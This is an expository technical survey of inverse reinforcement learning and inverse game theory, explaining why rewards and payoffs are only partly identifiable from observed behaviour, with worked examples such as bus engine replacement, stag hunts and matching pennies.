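*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) fits RLSP into a common framework with demonstrations, comparisons and other kinds of feedback by treating the observed state as if Alice had chosen it from all possible states. This requires changing the formula so that each state's score is the average reward of the pasts that end in it, with every past counted equally. Someone with no preferences would then be equally likely to produce any state. The change loses the distinction between a vase that survived because Alice was careful and one that was never in danger, which RLSP draws from the probabilities of the pasts.

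Research on household robots still infers preferences from how a room is arranged, but usually without simulating how it got that way. In *ConSOR* (2023), a robot sees a partly filled pantry, infers the owner's system and puts the remaining items where they belong. Because several systems can fit the items already on the shelves, *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) also uses earlier observations of the same user arranging things. One user puts the peanut butter on different shelves at different times but prefers to keep it next to the bread, and a robot that sees the kitchen only once might find it anywhere.

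Other projects infer past events instead of preferences. *Inferring Past Human Actions in Homes with Abductive Reasoning* (2022) trains models to list what a person has done from a single image. *MARPLE* (2024) is a benchmark for working out which of two agents caused a given state. One of its methods simulates what each agent would have done, much as RLSP does, but it learns the agents' policies from records of their past behaviour and does not infer a reward.

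*Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) also addresses incomplete instructions. A robot told to prepare an apple has to decide whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it, and people differ on all three. The robot's evidence is the person's earlier behaviour, which can show how she usually prepares an apple even when the kitchen is now spotless and holds no trace of it.

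## What remains undetermined about a single agent's reward

Several candidate rewards can remain because the agent's behaviour fits all of them, because the agent never faced the choice that would distinguish them, or because the summary function σ leaves the difference out of the observer's record. Collecting more records of the same kind resolves none of these ambiguities, and a more detailed record can resolve only the last.

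### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

In 1987 the economist John Rust published a model of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines. In a two-state version with invented numbers, an engine is either new or worn. If the manager keeps it, it is worn by the next month, and if she replaces it, the next month's engine is new. She is softmax-rational with temperature 1 and discount factor 0.9. Here are three possible rewards for her:

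| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a new engine | 3 | 1.2 | −0.08 |
| Replace a new engine | −1 | −1 | −2.62 |
| Keep a worn engine | 1 | 1.2 | −0.46 |
| Replace a worn engine | −1 | 1 | −1.00 |

Under reward A, buses run better on new engines and every replacement costs the same. Under reward B, wear makes no difference to running a bus, but the manager likes replacing worn engines. Reward C is the logarithm of the probability that she takes each action. All three lead her to keep 93% of new engines and replace 37% of worn ones, so an observer could not tell them apart even with a complete log of every engine the company ever owns.

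The rewards are related by potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and let

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \Phi(s').$$

Setting $\Phi(\text{new}) = 0$ and $\Phi(\text{worn}) = 2$ turns reward A into reward B. For example, the reward for keeping a worn engine becomes $1 + 2 - 0.9 \times 2 = 1.2$. If $Q$ solves the soft Bellman equations for $r$, then $Q + \Phi$ solves them for $\tilde r$, because the value of each next state rises by $\Phi(s')$ and the last term of the formula cancels the increase. Every action in a state gains the same amount, so the softmax probabilities, which depend only on differences between the actions' values, stay the same.

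Conversely, two rewards give the same softmax policy only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, attributes this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice, the econometric model that Rust used, and to Cao and colleagues, who proved it in 2021 for inverse reinforcement learning. In the econometric model, the agent always takes the best action, but each option's reward includes a random shock that only the agent sees. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of a softmax policy.

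The theorem assumes that the transition probabilities, discount factor and temperature are known. If the temperature is unknown, the overall scale of the reward is undetermined too, since doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves every choice probability unchanged.

### Choices the agent never faces

We cannot learn from a log of diesel engines how the manager would treat an electric bus. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a softmax-rational agent's trajectories do not constrain the reward at all in situations the agent cannot reach. Such an agent eventually tries every action, so this gap covers only unreachable situations.

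An agent that always takes a best action leaves more of its reward undetermined, because it also avoids states that it could reach. The rewards in those states could have any values that don't make going there worthwhile. For example, if someone never enters a casino, we can infer that she expects no gain from entering, but not which game she would play inside.

Chance outcomes can also hide part of the reward. Suppose a repair succeeds nine times in ten and the manager's reward depends on whether it succeeds. Her choices can reveal the average reward of attempting a repair, but not the separate rewards for success and failure. This ambiguity disappears if the observer assumes, as in most of the models here, that reward depends only on the state and the action.

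### Why a summary never adds information

Let $F(r)$ be the distribution of full records that reward $r$ produces, and let $h$ be the rule that computes the distribution of summaries from it, so that $G(r) = h(F(r))$. If $F(r_1) = F(r_2)$, then

$$G(r_1) = h(F(r_1)) = h(F(r_2)) = G(r_2).$$

Two rewards that cannot be distinguished using the full record therefore cannot be distinguished using any summary computed from it. This also holds when σ is random, provided, as before, that the probability of each summary depends only on the trajectory.

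A summary can, however, hide differences between rewards that the full record would reveal. The durations of Alice's commutes, for example, did not distinguish her taste for the park from her taste for the market. Similarly, if the bus company published only the share of its engines that it replaces each month, which is 28% in the long run, that figure would fit both a manager who takes wear into account and one who ignores it. With a full log, an observer could soon tell these two managers apart, but still could not distinguish between rewards A, B and C.

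### Which ambiguities matter for which uses

Skalse and colleagues use this reasoning to rank sources of data. They describe each source by the changes to the reward that it cannot reveal, even with unlimited data. One source ranks above another if it reveals every change that the other does and at least one more.

| Source of data | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two pieces of trajectory | Changes to impossible transitions |
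| Policy of a softmax-rational agent | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the outcomes of an action |
| Trajectories of a softmax-rational agent | The same, and any change to unreachable transitions |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

The first row assumes a person who says which of two pieces of behaviour is better and makes softmax errors. Her answers are more informative than those of someone who never errs, because her error rate shows how much the two pieces differ in value, while perfect answers show only which is better. This extra information comes entirely from the assumption that her errors follow the softmax formula.

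Uses of a reward fit into the same ranking. A data source is sufficient for a use if the changes to the reward that it can't detect don't affect that use. Many changes don't affect the search for an optimal policy in the original environment, so most sources are sufficient for that. The exception is a list of error-free comparisons, which doesn't determine how to weigh a small chance of a very good outcome against a guaranteed moderate one.

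Forecasts are harder, and how hard depends on what changes. The table gives the share of worn engines the manager will replace in two new situations.

| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present situation | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Each replacement earns a subsidy of 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| A new engine that is kept has an even chance of staying new | 53% | 33% | 37% |

If the observer knows what the subsidy is worth on the reward's scale, the subsidy adds a known amount to the reward. It doesn't change the transitions, so the three rewards still differ only by potential shaping. Longer-lasting engines do change the transitions, and even the direction of the predicted effect then depends on the reward. Replacing an engine becomes more worthwhile under reward A, but under reward B it becomes less attractive because the manager has to wait longer for the next worn engine.

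*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes cases of both kinds. Researchers learned a reward for Google Maps from 110 million trips, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16–24%. Potential shaping would not change such recommendations as long as each road still leads where it did before. In Denmark, where taxes on new cars had always been high, economists estimated what consumers wanted and predicted that lowering these taxes and raising the fuel tax would benefit most citizens, increase revenue and reduce emissions. The forecast also covered how people would trade cars under the new taxes, so it involved more than a known change in one payoff.

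Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that may depend on an action's outcome. They prove that if an action's outcome probabilities differ in the new environment, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any average value.

### Fixing the reward with an anchor

The feasible reward set contains every reward consistent with the observed behaviour under the assumed model of the agent. One way to choose a reward from this set is to normalise, by adding a condition that only one member satisfies. Economists usually do this by picking an anchor action whose reward they know or set to zero in every state.

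Suppose the accounts show that each replacement costs 1. Write $a_s$ for the anchor action in state $s$. With temperature 1, the softmax formula and the Bellman equation together give

$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_s)\, V(s') - \log \pi(a_s \mid s).$$

The only unknown here is $V$, and solving for it gives about 16.2 for a new engine and 14.6 for a worn one. Substituting these values into $r(s,a) = V(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) V(s')$ gives reward A, in which keeping a new engine earns 3 and keeping a worn one earns 1.

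Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction because, for any softmax behaviour, some reward that satisfies the anchor will fit. This is correct for behaviour in the present situation, but forecasts for a changed situation are reliable only if the anchor is true of the agent. If the manager's true reward were B, an observer who assumed that all replacements cost her the same would still infer reward A, and would predict 53% replacements of the longer-lasting engines when the true figure was 33%.

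*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) replaces the single anchor with a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = g(s).$$

The observer chooses the weights $\mu$ and must know the average $g$. Putting all the weight on one action reduces this to the anchor. The average can also come from a second dataset. One simulation with 20 actions combined a record of states and actions without rewards with a record of states and outcomes without actions. With 5,000 trajectories in the second record, the mean squared error of the inferred reward was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for the same method using only the first record and a correct anchor. With 100 trajectories, the second record made no clear difference. The outcomes in this test were noisy measurements of the reward itself, which few real datasets contain.

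Another approach restricts the form of the reward, for instance by letting it depend only on the state. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from a learner's, uses this restriction to separate the reward from the shaping term. According to Kang, the separation works only if transitions are also deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum.

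### Planning for the worst case or the average

Without a credible anchor, the observer can keep the whole feasible set and choose a decision that holds up across it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, minimise the largest possible loss:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal R} L(r,x),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the feasible set and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from decision $x$ if the true reward is $r$. Skalse and colleagues' test says only whether ambiguity can affect a use. This calculation also shows how much harm it can do.

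In Lazzati and Metelli's example, the observer has six pieces of evidence about how a simulated person values three objects on a road, and has to estimate how much she prefers one way of driving to another. Under the feasible rewards, this preference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.82, whereas an estimate from a reward picked arbitrarily from the set could be wrong by 1.64. The true value was 0.39, so the midpoint was off by only 0.19. But the range includes both negative and positive numbers, so the evidence did not establish which way of driving she preferred, and no rule for choosing a reward from the set could have established it.

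Worst-case planning can also be too cautious, since it gives far-fetched rewards as much influence as plausible ones. The alternative is to average over the set, which requires a prior. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show that a popular prior, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, gives some policies more weight before any data are observed because they are optimal for a larger share of those rewards. They instead bound the values that the rewards produce, which gives every policy equal weight in the original environment, though not necessarily in a new one.

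Under this prior, the average reward for a softmax-rational agent is, up to scale, the logarithm of the observed policy, which is reward C for the bus manager. With this reward, the soft Bellman equations give every state a value of zero whatever the transitions are, so the agent behaves the same way in each state even if the transitions change. This is why reward C predicts 37% for the longer-lasting engines. Although the average is not biased towards any particular goal, it contains no goal that could explain a change in behaviour.

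Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show something similar for agents that plan optimally with the average reward. When they reversed the movement commands in a grid, so that "left" moved the agent right, the new policy tended to repeat the expert's commands rather than reproduce her movements. This is reasonable if the expert cared about the commands themselves, but not if she was trying to reach a particular place.

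### Several environments and several demonstrators

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity whenever each reveals changes in the reward that the other doesn't, but they find that most sources have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment. Changing the environment helps more. If the bus company switches to the longer-lasting engines and the manager starts replacing 53% of worn ones, that rules out rewards B and C. In this example, the two environments together determine her reward up to a constant added to every entry, which affects no decision. The observer may have to wait for such a change or may be able to arrange one.

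Observing several demonstrators can also narrow the feasible set of rewards, even if none of them is very good. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that all demonstrators share one reward and that the observer has an upper bound $\varepsilon_k$ on how far demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible total reward. The method keeps only the rewards that satisfy every bound, and it requires no theory of why the demonstrators fall short. Because the demonstrators act separately, the ambiguity that arises only between players does not come up.

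A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if she spends enough time on choices that nobody has shown before and her bound is tight enough. The condition is demanding. Suppose the rewards of all state-action pairs sum to 1, earlier demonstrators have covered 1,000 pairs, and the newcomer spends 20% of her discounted time on other pairs. Her bound then has to be below 0.2/1,000, or 0.0002. If the condition fails, the set may still shrink.

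In one experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a 20 by 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one shortcut and otherwise took the best route without shortcuts. Kim and colleagues measured error as how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the optimum under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum-entropy method that pooled the demonstrations. Each demonstrator avoided the 19 shortcuts they didn't know, which under a softmax model counts as evidence that they dislike shortcuts.

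### When the model of the agent is wrong

The maximum-entropy method failed because it treated the agent's ignorance as random error. More demonstrations shaped by the same ignorance strengthened the mistaken inference, so the failure was not due to a lack of data.

A good fit does not rule out such a problem. Any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly softmax-rational for a reward equal to the policy's logarithm, so the softmax model can fit an agent that is careless or misinformed, or that chooses in a quite different way. If the model is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's own, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* states, citing two papers by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, *Misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) and *Partial identifiability and misspecification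 in inverse reinforcement learning* (2026).

A small error in the model of how an agent chooses can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose an operator values a safe procedure 12 units above a dangerous one. A softmax-rational operator would choose the dangerous one about six times in a million, but this operator also presses the wrong button 1% of the time. An observer who uses a softmax model without slips sees 1% dangerous choices and infers a difference of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ units. If somebody then offers the operator 6 units to use the dangerous procedure, the observer predicts that the operator will use it 80% of the time. The operator will actually use it about 1% of the time, mostly because of slips. The slips affect only one choice in a hundred, but they greatly change the inferred reward because it depends on the logarithm of the rare choice's probability.

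One response is to assume less. Kim and colleagues' bounds allow for ignorance, slips and bad habits, but the observer needs some basis for setting them. A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward, while one that is too loose excludes very little. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown bounds as adjustable settings, so the observer's choice of settings partly determines the answer.

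Another approach is to ask only for a good imitation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of features, including cases where no such reward explains the expert's behaviour. They prove that the gap in fit between the learned policy and the best policy available under such rewards shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories. This guarantee is useful for making a machine act like the expert, but a large dataset can still give a precise estimate of a reward that differs from what the expert values.

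Even if the softmax formula describes an agent's choices exactly, it doesn't explain why they vary. Kang shows that a log of states and actions cannot be used to tell whether an agent values variety or responds to shocks nobody else sees. A machine that always recommended the bus manager's most common choice would deprive her of some variety if she values it, but if she is responding to shocks, it would advise her to ignore problems only she can see, such as a crack she has just noticed in the engine.

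## Inferring payoffs from equilibrium play

When agents respond to one another, an observer cannot interpret their choices one at a time. Suppose Alice takes the tunnel because Bob takes the bridge, and would switch if he did. Her choice is evidence about her payoff only when considered together with Bob's choice. Observers therefore usually assume that the players have reached a Nash equilibrium and look for payoffs that would make the observed choices an equilibrium.

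### The equilibrium inequalities

Suppose each player $i$ takes action $a_i^*$, and write $a_{-i}^*$ for everyone else's actions. These actions form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i', a_{-i}^*) .$$

When Alice takes the tunnel and Bob takes the bridge, equilibrium implies two inequalities. Alice must like an empty tunnel at least as much as a shared bridge, and Bob must like an empty bridge at least as much as a shared tunnel. Neither inequality involves the outcome in which they swap roads, because both would have to change their choice. Alice's payoff from a shared tunnel doesn't appear either, since only Bob could cause that outcome. The inequalities constrain a player's payoff only in outcomes where everyone else sticks to the equilibrium.

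This leaves most payoffs in a larger game unconstrained. Seven drivers with four routes each have 16,384 possible outcomes, and each outcome has seven payoffs, for a total of 114,688. One observed equilibrium gives 21 inequalities that involve only 28 of these payoffs, and observing the same equilibrium again adds no new inequalities.

If players randomise, the inequalities compare average payoffs, and any two actions that a player uses must give that player the same average payoff. When Alice and Bob both choose by tossing coins, every outcome eventually occurs, but Alice's behaviour still gives only one equation for her four payoffs, which sets her average payoff from the bridge equal to her average payoff from the tunnel.

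### A stag hunt with one observed outcome

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) uses a stag hunt to show how much this matters. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In the true game, each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. Both (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are equilibria.

An observer who has seen only (Stag, Stag) can conclude that neither hunter would gain by going after hare alone, and nothing else. Freihaut and Ramponi give two other sets of payoffs that fit:

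| Outcome | True game | Alternative A | Alternative B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First stag, second hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| First hare, second stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Under alternative A, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so the hunters no longer have a coordination problem. Under alternative B, a hunter who chases hare while the other hunts stag does well at the other's expense, but if both chase hare, both do very badly. This creates two new equilibria, in each of which one hunter chases hare and the other hunts stag.

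Those new equilibria depend on an exact tie, since a hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 2 either way. If chasing hare alone gave 1.9, only (Stag, Stag) would remain. The last row doesn't depend on a tie. Both hunters must switch to get from (Stag, Stag) to (Hare, Hare), so (Stag, Stag) would still be an equilibrium if the −10 were 1,000.

### Feasible rewards and multiple equilibria

For games, Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible reward set as all combinations of rewards, one for each player, under which the observed strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every state. If the players don't randomise, we can write each player's feasible rewards as

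$$R_i(s,a) = V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i(s') - A_i(s,a),$$

where $a$ now lists the actions of all players, $P$ gives the transition probabilities and $V_i$ can be any function of the state. The last term, $A_i$, is zero for the equilibrium actions and cannot be negative when player $i$ alone departs from them. When anyone else departs, it can be any number. The terms with $V_i$ are potential shaping, which already left a lone agent's reward undetermined. The complete freedom of $A_i$ when others depart is specific to games.

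In games, it is also ambiguous which equilibrium the players will choose. A lone agent's optimal policies all earn the same total reward, but equilibria can differ in value, as with the 3 and the 1 in the stag hunt. Someone who knew the hunters' payoffs exactly still could not predict which equilibrium they would play. For this reason, Freihaut and Ramponi judge an inferred reward by the regret of the strategies it leads to, measured with the true payoffs, not by how much those strategies earn.

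They also consider a stricter definition, under which a reward is feasible only if every equilibrium of the true game remains an equilibrium. This would rule out both alternatives in the table, since neither makes (Hare, Hare) an equilibrium. But the observer has usually seen only one equilibrium, and Freihaut and Ramponi acknowledge that computing even one is intractable in general.

Another option is to choose one member of the feasible set by a rule. *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (2025) picks the set's incenter, roughly the point furthest from its boundaries, to maximize the parameter error under which the observed play remains an equilibrium. The observer chooses this rule, as with Ng and Russell's way of breaking ties.

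### Learning each player's reward separately

A simple approach is to run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for each player in turn, holding the other players at their observed strategies. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) proves that the observed play is then at least approximately an equilibrium under the learned rewards. Because the method never computes an equilibrium, it needs much less computation than methods that do.

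The weakness of this method is that the learned reward can ignore the other players' actions. Fu and colleagues demonstrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach the same junction. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 10. Given a record of the first driver swerving and the second going straight, the method assigned the first driver 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, and the second 0.267 for going straight and −0.233 for swerving, regardless of what the other driver does. These payoffs reproduce the observed play with zero regret but omit the penalty for crashing, so two drivers who both had the second driver's learned payoffs would drive straight into each other.

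Fu and colleagues then tested whether learned rewards still work against new opponents. They simulated a four-bidder auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. They learned one bidder's reward, lowered the average valuations of the other three by 1, and let all four reach a new equilibrium. The table gives the average payoff of the bidder whose reward they learned.

| Source of the bidder's strategy | Original opponents | New opponents |
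|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copy of the original strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Reward learned as a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Reward with only the valuation unknown | 0.252 | 0.458 |

Against new opponents, the neural network did no better than copying, as the gap between them is well within the variation across ten runs. In the last row, Fu and colleagues gave the method the auction's payoff formula, which is the item's value minus the price for a winner and zero for everyone else, so the bids had to determine only one number. This reward was transferable mainly because of the auction's rules.

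### Predicting play without choosing a payoff

Suppose a radio station picks Alice or Bob at random each morning and tells that person to take the tunnel and the other to take the bridge. Neither gains by ignoring the announcement as long as the other follows it, and both always have a road to themselves. This is a correlated equilibrium: a probability distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions such that no player whose instruction is $x$ would do better with some other action $y$:

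$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(x, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(y, a_{-i}) - u_i(x, a_{-i})\big] \le 0 .$$

A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players choose independently. Players can end up with correlated play without an actual announcer if they keep adjusting to one another by simple learning rules.

Correlated equilibria don't remove the ambiguity about payoffs. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, use a result that describes all the correlated equilibria of a two-player coordination game with two actions per player. These equilibria depend on the eight payoffs only through two ratios, one for each player. In the true stag hunt, the ratio is 3 for both hunters, because each loses three times as much by failing to match a stag hunter as by failing to match a hare hunter. Someone who knew every correlated equilibrium would learn nothing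 about the payoffs beyond these two ratios.

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, avoid the problem by predicting behaviour without settling on one payoff. They assume that payoffs are weighted sums of known features, such as travel time and fuel, with unknown weights $w$. For each deviation $f$, such as "take the bridge when told to take the tunnel", let $r_f(\sigma)$ be the list of average changes in the features that it would cause. The regret is then $w \cdot r_f(\sigma)$. If $\sigma$ is the observed play, the predicted play $\hat\sigma$ has to satisfy

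$$\max_f\; w \cdot r_f(\hat\sigma) \;\le\; \max_f\; w \cdot r_f(\sigma) \quad \text{for every } w .$$

Whatever the players want, they must have no more reason to abandon the predicted play than the observed play. Waugh and colleagues prove that this is the same as requiring each $r_f(\hat\sigma)$ to be a weighted average of the observed lists:

$$r_f(\hat\sigma) = \sum_g \eta_{fg}\, r_g(\sigma), \qquad \eta_{fg} \ge 0, \quad \sum_g \eta_{fg} = 1 .$$

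This condition no longer depends on the unknown weights $w$. Waugh and colleagues call a prediction that meets it an inverse correlated equilibrium. Usually many predictions meet it, so they choose the one with the highest entropy. The observer only has to estimate the average feature changes, which takes far fewer observations than estimating the probability of every outcome.

In a simulated game with seven drivers and four routes, the method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations, while counting outcomes needed about 10,000 to overtake it. The method also predicted play in modified versions of the game, such as ones with an extra road or an eighth driver. Its error there was between 2.97 and 3.48, compared with 3.35 to 4.18 for a logistic regression that did not use regret. Guessing would have given an error of about 6.8, and knowing the true probabilities about 2.7.

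Results on real data were more modest. In an extended version of the paper, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018) analysed 2,205 quarterly records of six hotel chains opening and closing hotels in 40 Texas counties. Their method improved by 6.3% on a baseline that ignored the counties' features, compared with 4.3% for a single-agent method and 2.6% for logistic regression. All three predicted equally well whether any chain would act, so modelling the competition helped only in predicting which chain would. In a laboratory market-entry game, much of the method's advantage over logistic regression disappeared once the regression also had a summary of earlier rounds.

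### When every player is softmax-rational

If all the players are softmax-rational, how often they make inferior choices reveals how much those choices cost them. Economists call the result a quantal response equilibrium, and computer scientists often speak of an entropy-regularised game. Let $\mu(a)$ and $\nu(b)$ be the probabilities with which two players choose their actions. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula for the first player gives

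$$\sum_b \nu(b)\,\big[u_1(a,b) - u_1(a',b)\big] = \lambda_1 \log \frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(a')} ,$$

where $\lambda_1$ is that player's temperature. The second player's equation has the same form. Once the observer knows the choice frequencies and temperatures, these equations are linear in the unknown payoffs.

Freihaut and Ramponi apply this to the stag hunt. Suppose the hunters have temperatures of 2 and 1. They then choose stag 78% and 89% of the time, respectively. Let $x$ be what a hunter gains by choosing stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and $y$ the same gain when the other hunts hare. If the observer knows that both hunters have the same payoffs, the equations are

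$$0.89x + 0.11y = 2\ln\frac{0.78}{0.22} \approx 2.53, \qquad 0.78x + 0.22y = \ln\frac{0.89}{0.11} \approx 2.09 .$$

The solution is $x \approx 2.97$ and $y \approx -1.03$, close to the true values of 3 and −1. This rules out alternative A, where $y$ is 1, and alternative B, where $x$ is 0 and $y$ is 9. But we can solve for both unknowns only because the hunters' temperatures differ. With equal temperatures and identical strategies, the two equations would be the same and could not determine both $x$ and $y$.

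Without such symmetry, there are far too few equations to determine the payoffs. Two players with six actions each have 60 payoff differences that could affect their choices, but their choice frequencies give only ten equations. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that the payoffs of a zero-sum game (where one player's gain is the other's loss) can be determined up to a constant if each payoff is the sum of two terms, one for each player's action. This is a drastic assumption, because it means that a player's immediate gain from switching actions doesn't depend on what the other player does.

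They adopt the softmax model partly because it is supposed to leave only one equilibrium. That is true of zero-sum games but not of games in general. The true stag hunt has at least three equilibria when both hunters have a temperature of 0.25, with each hunter choosing stag about 3%, 13% or nearly 100% of the time. The equations hold at all three, so an observer can use them to infer payoffs, but predicting behaviour still requires knowing which equilibrium the hunters will play.

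### The rank condition

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, work out when the equations have a unique solution in two-player zero-sum games. They write the first player's payoff as $Q(a,b) = \phi(a,b) \cdot \theta$, a weighted sum of $d$ known features. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions and the same temperature $\lambda$, there are $m + n - 2$ equations:

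$$\sum_b \nu(b)\,\big[\phi(a,b) - \phi(1,b)\big] \cdot \theta = \lambda \log \frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)}, \qquad a = 2, \dots, m,$$

$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,\big[\phi(a,b) - \phi(a,1)\big] \cdot \theta = -\lambda \log \frac{\nu(b)}{\nu(1)}, \qquad b = 2, \dots, n.$$

The vectors that multiply $\theta$ form the rows of a matrix. The weights are unique exactly when this matrix has rank $d$, meaning that $d$ of its rows are linearly independent. This requires at least $d$ equations, but having that many may not be enough.

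Matching pennies shows how the condition can fail. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins one prize from the other player if both show heads, another if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the prizes are 2 for heads and 1 for tails, and the temperature is 1. The matcher then shows heads 52% of the time and the opponent 36%, and the true prizes are the only solution to the two equations. If the prizes are equal, however, both players show heads half the time, however large the prizes are. Both equations then imply only that the prizes are equal, so the observer cannot tell how large they are.

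When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues compute a set of weights that approximately satisfy the equations and are not too large. They prove that this set approaches the true feasible set as the number of observations $N$ grows, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

The simulations included a case where the observed play determined the payoffs and one where it did not. In the first, the players had four and six actions and there were two unknown weights. The estimates approached the true weights at about the expected rate as $N$ rose from a thousand to a million. In the second, the players had six actions each and there were six unknown weights. This gave ten equations, but too few were independent to determine the weights. The estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones, although the strategies they implied did converge to the true strategies. Checking only how well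 the model predicted play would therefore not have revealed that the payoffs were wrong.

In games with several steps, the equations determine the long-run value of each pair of actions. The observer must then subtract the expected value of the next state to get the reward, so the rank condition must hold at every later step too. In Liao and colleagues' simulation of a six-step game with four states, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 cut the error in the strategies by two thirds, from 0.0071 to 0.0024, but the error in the rewards fell only from 2.46 to 1.44.

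Rare actions also make payoffs harder to infer, because the equations contain the logarithms of their probabilities. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples needed grows 16-fold when the probability of the rarest action is halved.

### How hard the computation is

Computing a Nash equilibrium from known payoffs is PPAD-complete, as Aguirre Salazar and colleagues note, which means nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for it. The inverse problem can be easier, because the equilibrium inequalities are linear in the payoffs once the observer knows how the players behave. The main obstacle is the number of possible outcomes, which is about $10^{30}$ for fifty drivers with four routes each.

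Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, get around this in games that a few parameters can describe. In a congestion game, for example, the delay on a road depends only on how many drivers use it, so there is no need to list a separate payoff for every outcome. For such games, they show how to find payoffs consistent with a given correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game's description. The payoffs found this way need not be the players' own.

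The observer also has to know the structure of the game. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show that if the observer must work out both the payoffs and the structure, for instance which players affect one another, the problem is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. With ten players, there are about 35 trillion possible networks of who affects whom. Particular games may still be manageable, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. An observer of traffic can take the structure from a road map, but in a study of competing firms, who affects whom may be what the observer wants to find out.

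## Incomplete, noisy and aggregated records of games

The equilibrium inequalities compare what each player did with that player's alternatives, so the observer needs to know what every player did. Records of real games often contain less. A sensor may count cars without identifying the drivers, a camera may miss one player, and a market may publish only prices and totals. The summary function σ describes this loss of information as it does for a single agent, but the observer must infer the missing play from the incentives of several players at once.

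### A counter in the tunnel

Suppose the only record of Alice's and Bob's commutes is a counter in the tunnel, which shows one car every morning. As before, each road takes twenty minutes for a driver who has it alone and thirty if both use it. Let $a$ be how many extra minutes of driving Alice would accept to use the tunnel instead of the bridge, and $b$ the same for Bob. A negative number means the driver prefers the bridge.

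If the car in the tunnel is Alice's, equilibrium requires $a \ge -10$ and $b \le 10$. If it is Bob's, equilibrium requires $a \le 10$ and $b \ge -10$. The counter doesn't show whose car it is, so the observer can rule out only the cases where both drivers like the tunnel by more than the equivalent of ten minutes ($a, b > 10$) or both dislike it by more than that ($a, b < -10$).

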